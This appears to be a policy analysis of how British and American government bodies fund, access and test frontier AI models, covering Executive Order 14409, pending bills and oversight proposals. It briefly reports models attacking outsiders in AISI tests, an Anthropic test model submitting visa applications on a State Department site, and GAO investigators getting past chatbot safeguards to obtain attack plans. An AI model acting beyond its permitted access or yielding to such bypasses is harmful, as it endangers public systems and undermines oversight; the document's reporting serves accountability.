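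Grants are harder to compare. The Laboratory for AI Security Research, a British partnership between security agencies and universities, started in November 2024 with £8.22 million of public money. AISI's Challenge Fund offered outside researchers £5 million in 2025, in grants of up to £200,000. Adding such grants to AISI's core budget may count the same money twice, because AISI may pay for them out of that budget.

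The difference in funding matters most for slow tests that need many people. Active Site's laboratory trial cost nearly a fifth of CAISSI's annual budget, and a trial large enough to detect a doubling of the novices' success rate might cost over $6 million. Once AISI had built its hardest cyber range, a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than $200. A testing body with little money therefore has a reason to concentrate on cyber tests and leave laboratory trials to others.

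### What defence and intelligence budgets hide

These figures leave out the security agencies. Britain plans to spend £298 billion on its armed forces over the next four years, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. That is about 1,240 times AISI's £240 million. Some of it will pay for testing military AI, but the total does not show how much. The same announcement describes a £180 million programme, three times AISI's yearly core budget, that pays British companies to develop AI for the state rather than to look for weaknesses in it. One of the programme's first two contracts is for software to help the Ministry of Defence run AI on the front line.

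The NCSC, which advised British organisations on AISI's latest cyber results, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Britain publishes a single spending total for its intelligence agencies. The United States also publishes totals for intelligence spending but keeps the NSA's budget secret.

A single classified budget item can be far larger than a civilian testing budget. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that Senate Republicans recommended a $2.1 billion "classified adjustment" to a space-launch programme in their 2027 defence spending bill. The money presumably has nothing to do with testing AI, but it equals 210 years of CAISI's funding. The United States publicly spends less than Britain on assessing threats from AI, but outsiders cannot tell whether its total spending is also lower, because classified budgets could include more.

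### Access by agreement

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. CAISI is in much the same position. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. According to NIST, the agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release, including in classified environments, and experts from other parts of the government can take part. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

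Access can range from using the public product to training the model further. AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's cyber safeguards, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports. However, AISI often cannot train the closed models it tests.

In return, developers can learn about vulnerabilities before they release a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens at this stage, and a company would rather hear about them from a government tester than from press reports.

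Voluntary agreements are weak because the company can end them. A testing body that fears losing access may also soften what it publishes. AISI's reports on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra described both models attacking outsiders, which is evidence against such softening, though readers cannot see what AISI chose not to publish.

Companies can also turn to independent evaluation firms. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted these firms, but the Associated Press (AP) notes that the companies can limit the firms' access and dispense with their evaluations. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, told the AP that this leaves government testers with an "unclear mission". A government body does have some advantages over such a firm, because it can compare results with secret intelligence and its income does not depend on the company whose model it tests.

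### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026 and gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a testing process. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes these steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities.
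2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets that threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access.

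Government review under the order is voluntary, though people often describe it as compulsory. Agencies must build the review process, but developers can decline to use it. The order also bars reading this section as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Even if the NSA director designates a model as covered, the order gives nobody the power to stop its release.

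The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, which may be some time before the public can use it. This gap is meant to let companies that run critical infrastructure repair their systems first. In the order, Trump also tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. If the agencies manage this, early access will favour large companies less.

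The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that gave excellent help with nerve agents but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The order provides no money, so agencies have to carry it out with whatever Congress has given them. The only cost it assigns is that of its own publication, which the Department of War pays.

A White House official said that agencies had completed the framework by the August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could read Trump's instructions to the agencies but not the framework itself.

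A company may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a government that is also its customer. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes technology companies offering safety ideas in August to keep their federal contracts. The promise not to require licences applies only to one section of the order, so the government can still use other powers. It had already used them that year to block Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

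### The dispute over British access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes this as the first time AISI had been left out of testing before an Anthropic release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a House of Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

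On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

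As reported, this was a request to delay access rather than an order to refuse it. A senior American official called the request "our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had seen Astra first or the policy was newer than the official implied.

The official explained that the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. This makes some sense, because an unreleased model without filters is valuable to thieves, and every organisation that holds or uses it gives them another place where they might break in. American agencies may also want to fix flaws the model finds in their own networks before any foreign government, even a friendly one, learns about them.

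This leaves a second team with less time. If American agencies took the full 30 days and the company released the model on day 31, AISI would have no time to test it before release. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, and they would catch more mistakes by working independently. British and American hospitals and banks also run much of the same software, so when AISI finds a flaw, defenders in both countries may benefit.

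On 11 October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed a report in The Telegraph that the White House had reversed its decision. The Indian Express reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that month that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the September request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement did not show that AISI had regained access to those two companies' models.

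AISI's later work is better evidence of its access to models. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it in November. Its study of how Mythos 5 behaves also includes results for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 with their cyber filters off, so AISI must have had more access to both than an ordinary customer at some point after September.

Narayan advised being "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when a country relies on someone else's technology. Other countries have less direct access. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway and Britain agreed in November to explore sharing what they know about testing and about the risks of advanced models. If AISI lost its access, it would have less to share with Norway.

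### Incident reports and bills in Congress

The White House has made one demand of AI companies that it does not call voluntary. In October 2026, it told them to report incidents involving government systems after Anthropic disclosed such incidents, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). In one case, an Anthropic test model had submitted 19 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website in August. The White House's Super Intelligence Force called reporting and fixing such incidents a national security duty. *US requires AI companies to report incidents* (UA.News) notes that it was unclear how the government would check compliance or punish companies that ignored the demand.

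News coverage can blur the difference between reporting an incident and submitting a model for review. A company can report an incident only after something has gone wrong and the company has noticed. In September Trump had also asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor that either.

The American AI Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make AI reviews mandatory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes its main provisions.

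| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must do | Nothing | Give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans |
| Dangers covered | Cyber | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological |
| Time for testing | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | 30 days before release, with a possible 30 more |
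| Effect of the result | The model may be designated as covered | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |

If the NSA missed its deadline under the bill, the developer could release the model anyway. This would prevent the government from blocking a model by doing nothing, but an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined. The 60-day deadline is also too short for a laboratory trial like Active Site's, so the NSA would have to rely on exam questions and graded plans to assess a model's biological risks.

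An American law would also do little about a company in Beijing that publishes its models' weights. Gottheimer has proposed a separate bill to address this, which would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. That would protect the government from depending on them, but criminals could still download them.

Neither bill is likely to pass soon. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Democrats will then control both chambers. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, may return with wider incident reporting and compulsory audits of AI systems that help build new models.

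The annual defence bill is the other possible route. The House has passed its version for 2027, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 in July, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House version would extend a law under which companies and the government share information about cyber threats, and members of both parties want to add limits on selling advanced chips to China. These measures would affect how quickly defenders hear about attacks and how quickly China can train models, but they would not require developers to submit models for testing.

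### CAISI's leadership and its silence

While the security agencies' role grew, the civilian centre lost leaders and stopped most of its public work. In April 2026 the White House asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials linked this to the administration's quarrel with the company, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by the Hindustan Times. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

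Accounts of when the centre stopped publishing seem to contradict one another. The dates are easier to follow in order:

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| June | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing assessments while agencies carry out the executive order |
| July | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2 and, with AISI, one of Kimi K3 |
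| August | Congress starts asking why the public reports have stopped |
| November | The Associated Press reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research |

The June instruction was meant to apply only while agencies implemented the order, and CAISI kept testing models internally. Both July assessments were of Chinese models, which Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate publicly, and they revealed nothing about unreleased American models. The most likely explanation is that officials allowed an exception for Chinese models in July and that no further reports followed. This is inferred from the dates, but it fits all the accounts. If so, the halt reported in November had already lasted several months.

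The public had never seen most of the centre's work. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, and its published comparisons of Chinese models account for only a few of them. The halt therefore removed the part outsiders could check, while the government kept receiving the rest.

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously, in the ABC News story, that the centre's staff have also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think the president's attention could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, since a well-funded centre may still be unable to publish its findings. The July reports don't support either view over the other, because a political office would have had no obvious reason to suppress findings about a rival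 country's models. A better test would be whether the centre publishes evidence of a serious weakness in a leading American model.

Officials and companies disagree about who should do the evaluations. According to The Wall Street Journal, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, support a larger role for security in them. Some of their colleagues complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI asked for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. It may value the centre's skill, but it also has an interest in dealing with a familiar civilian body that cannot delay a release. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow American companies down.

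### One agency that sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, makes the most detailed objection to the executive order in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It argues that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no outside check, so nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It also objects that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company the government rejects cannot tell why.

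As the order is worded, power is slightly less concentrated than this suggests, because three agencies develop the benchmark together and the NSA director has to consult several officials. But consulting these officials does not require their agreement, and all of them work for the same president.

An outside team can help a little by repeating a test, but it is more useful for noticing flaws in the test itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that the threshold is success in at least three of ten runs on a cyber range. A model with a true success rate of 25% would reach it 47% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would fall short 17% of the time. If a second team added ten runs and the threshold became six of 20, these figures would fall only to 38% and 13%. Extra runs alone would not have revealed a flaw such as the loophole in CAISI's version of CVE-Bench.

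The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. It names four candidates, run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. These centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each organisation does.

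The proposal would make assessors independent of developers but not of the government, because the centres earn their money from the agencies whose judgement they would check. A centre that depends on Pentagon contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA director that he is wrong. Congress could reduce this problem by paying for the assessments separately and requiring each centre to send its findings to the relevant committees as well as to the NSA.

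There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves inside security agencies. The NSA knows which techniques hostile states use and which American networks are weak, so it can build a benchmark around them. Developers would also find it harder to aim just below a threshold that is secret. Handing a model to another organisation also takes time, which matters when the limit is 30 days. The federation accepts that an extra assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have the staff and facilities.

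Gottheimer also argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. This is a fair point about most private evaluation firms, but it does not answer the federation, which names centres that already do classified work.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It collects intelligence by breaking into foreign networks, so a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful to it as well as dangerous. It might prefer to keep a flaw secret rather than have it repaired. The order partly addresses this by setting up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to check vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs, but the NSA takes part in that too.

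Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that treating the safety of AI models as a national security matter pushes aside their risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The executive order's benchmark supports his point because it measures only cyber capabilities. It is reasonable to keep the benchmark secret if the threat is secret, but that does not justify withholding the criteria for trusted partners.

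In Britain, different bodies test the model and decide how to respond to it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the Zero Energy tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations how to respond. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, received the findings before their publication on 1 December. AISI had also written to him on 29 November (AI Security Institute, 2026), and Downing Street published the letter the next day. Separating these roles makes it easier for one body to notice another's mistake, although AISI and the NCSC both answer to ministers. It gave none of them control over the model. OpenAI had released it two weeks earlier, with stricter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and OpenAI alone decided that those safeguards were good enough.

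Congress can test AI systems through its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does not answer to the president. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in the spring of 2026. Investigators used two of them to plan an attack with an explosive device and two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. They got past each system's safeguards within 12 hours of testing, and GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable.

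The investigators used outside sources and their own experience as well as the AI products, and nobody tried to write the same plans without AI, so the tests do not measure uplift, meaning how much the AI helped. GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to compare the four products. It published its conclusion but withheld the prompts and methods. GAO could run the tests without the companies' permission only because all four products were already on sale. An auditor examining a model before its release would need the developer's permission, as AISI and CAISI do.
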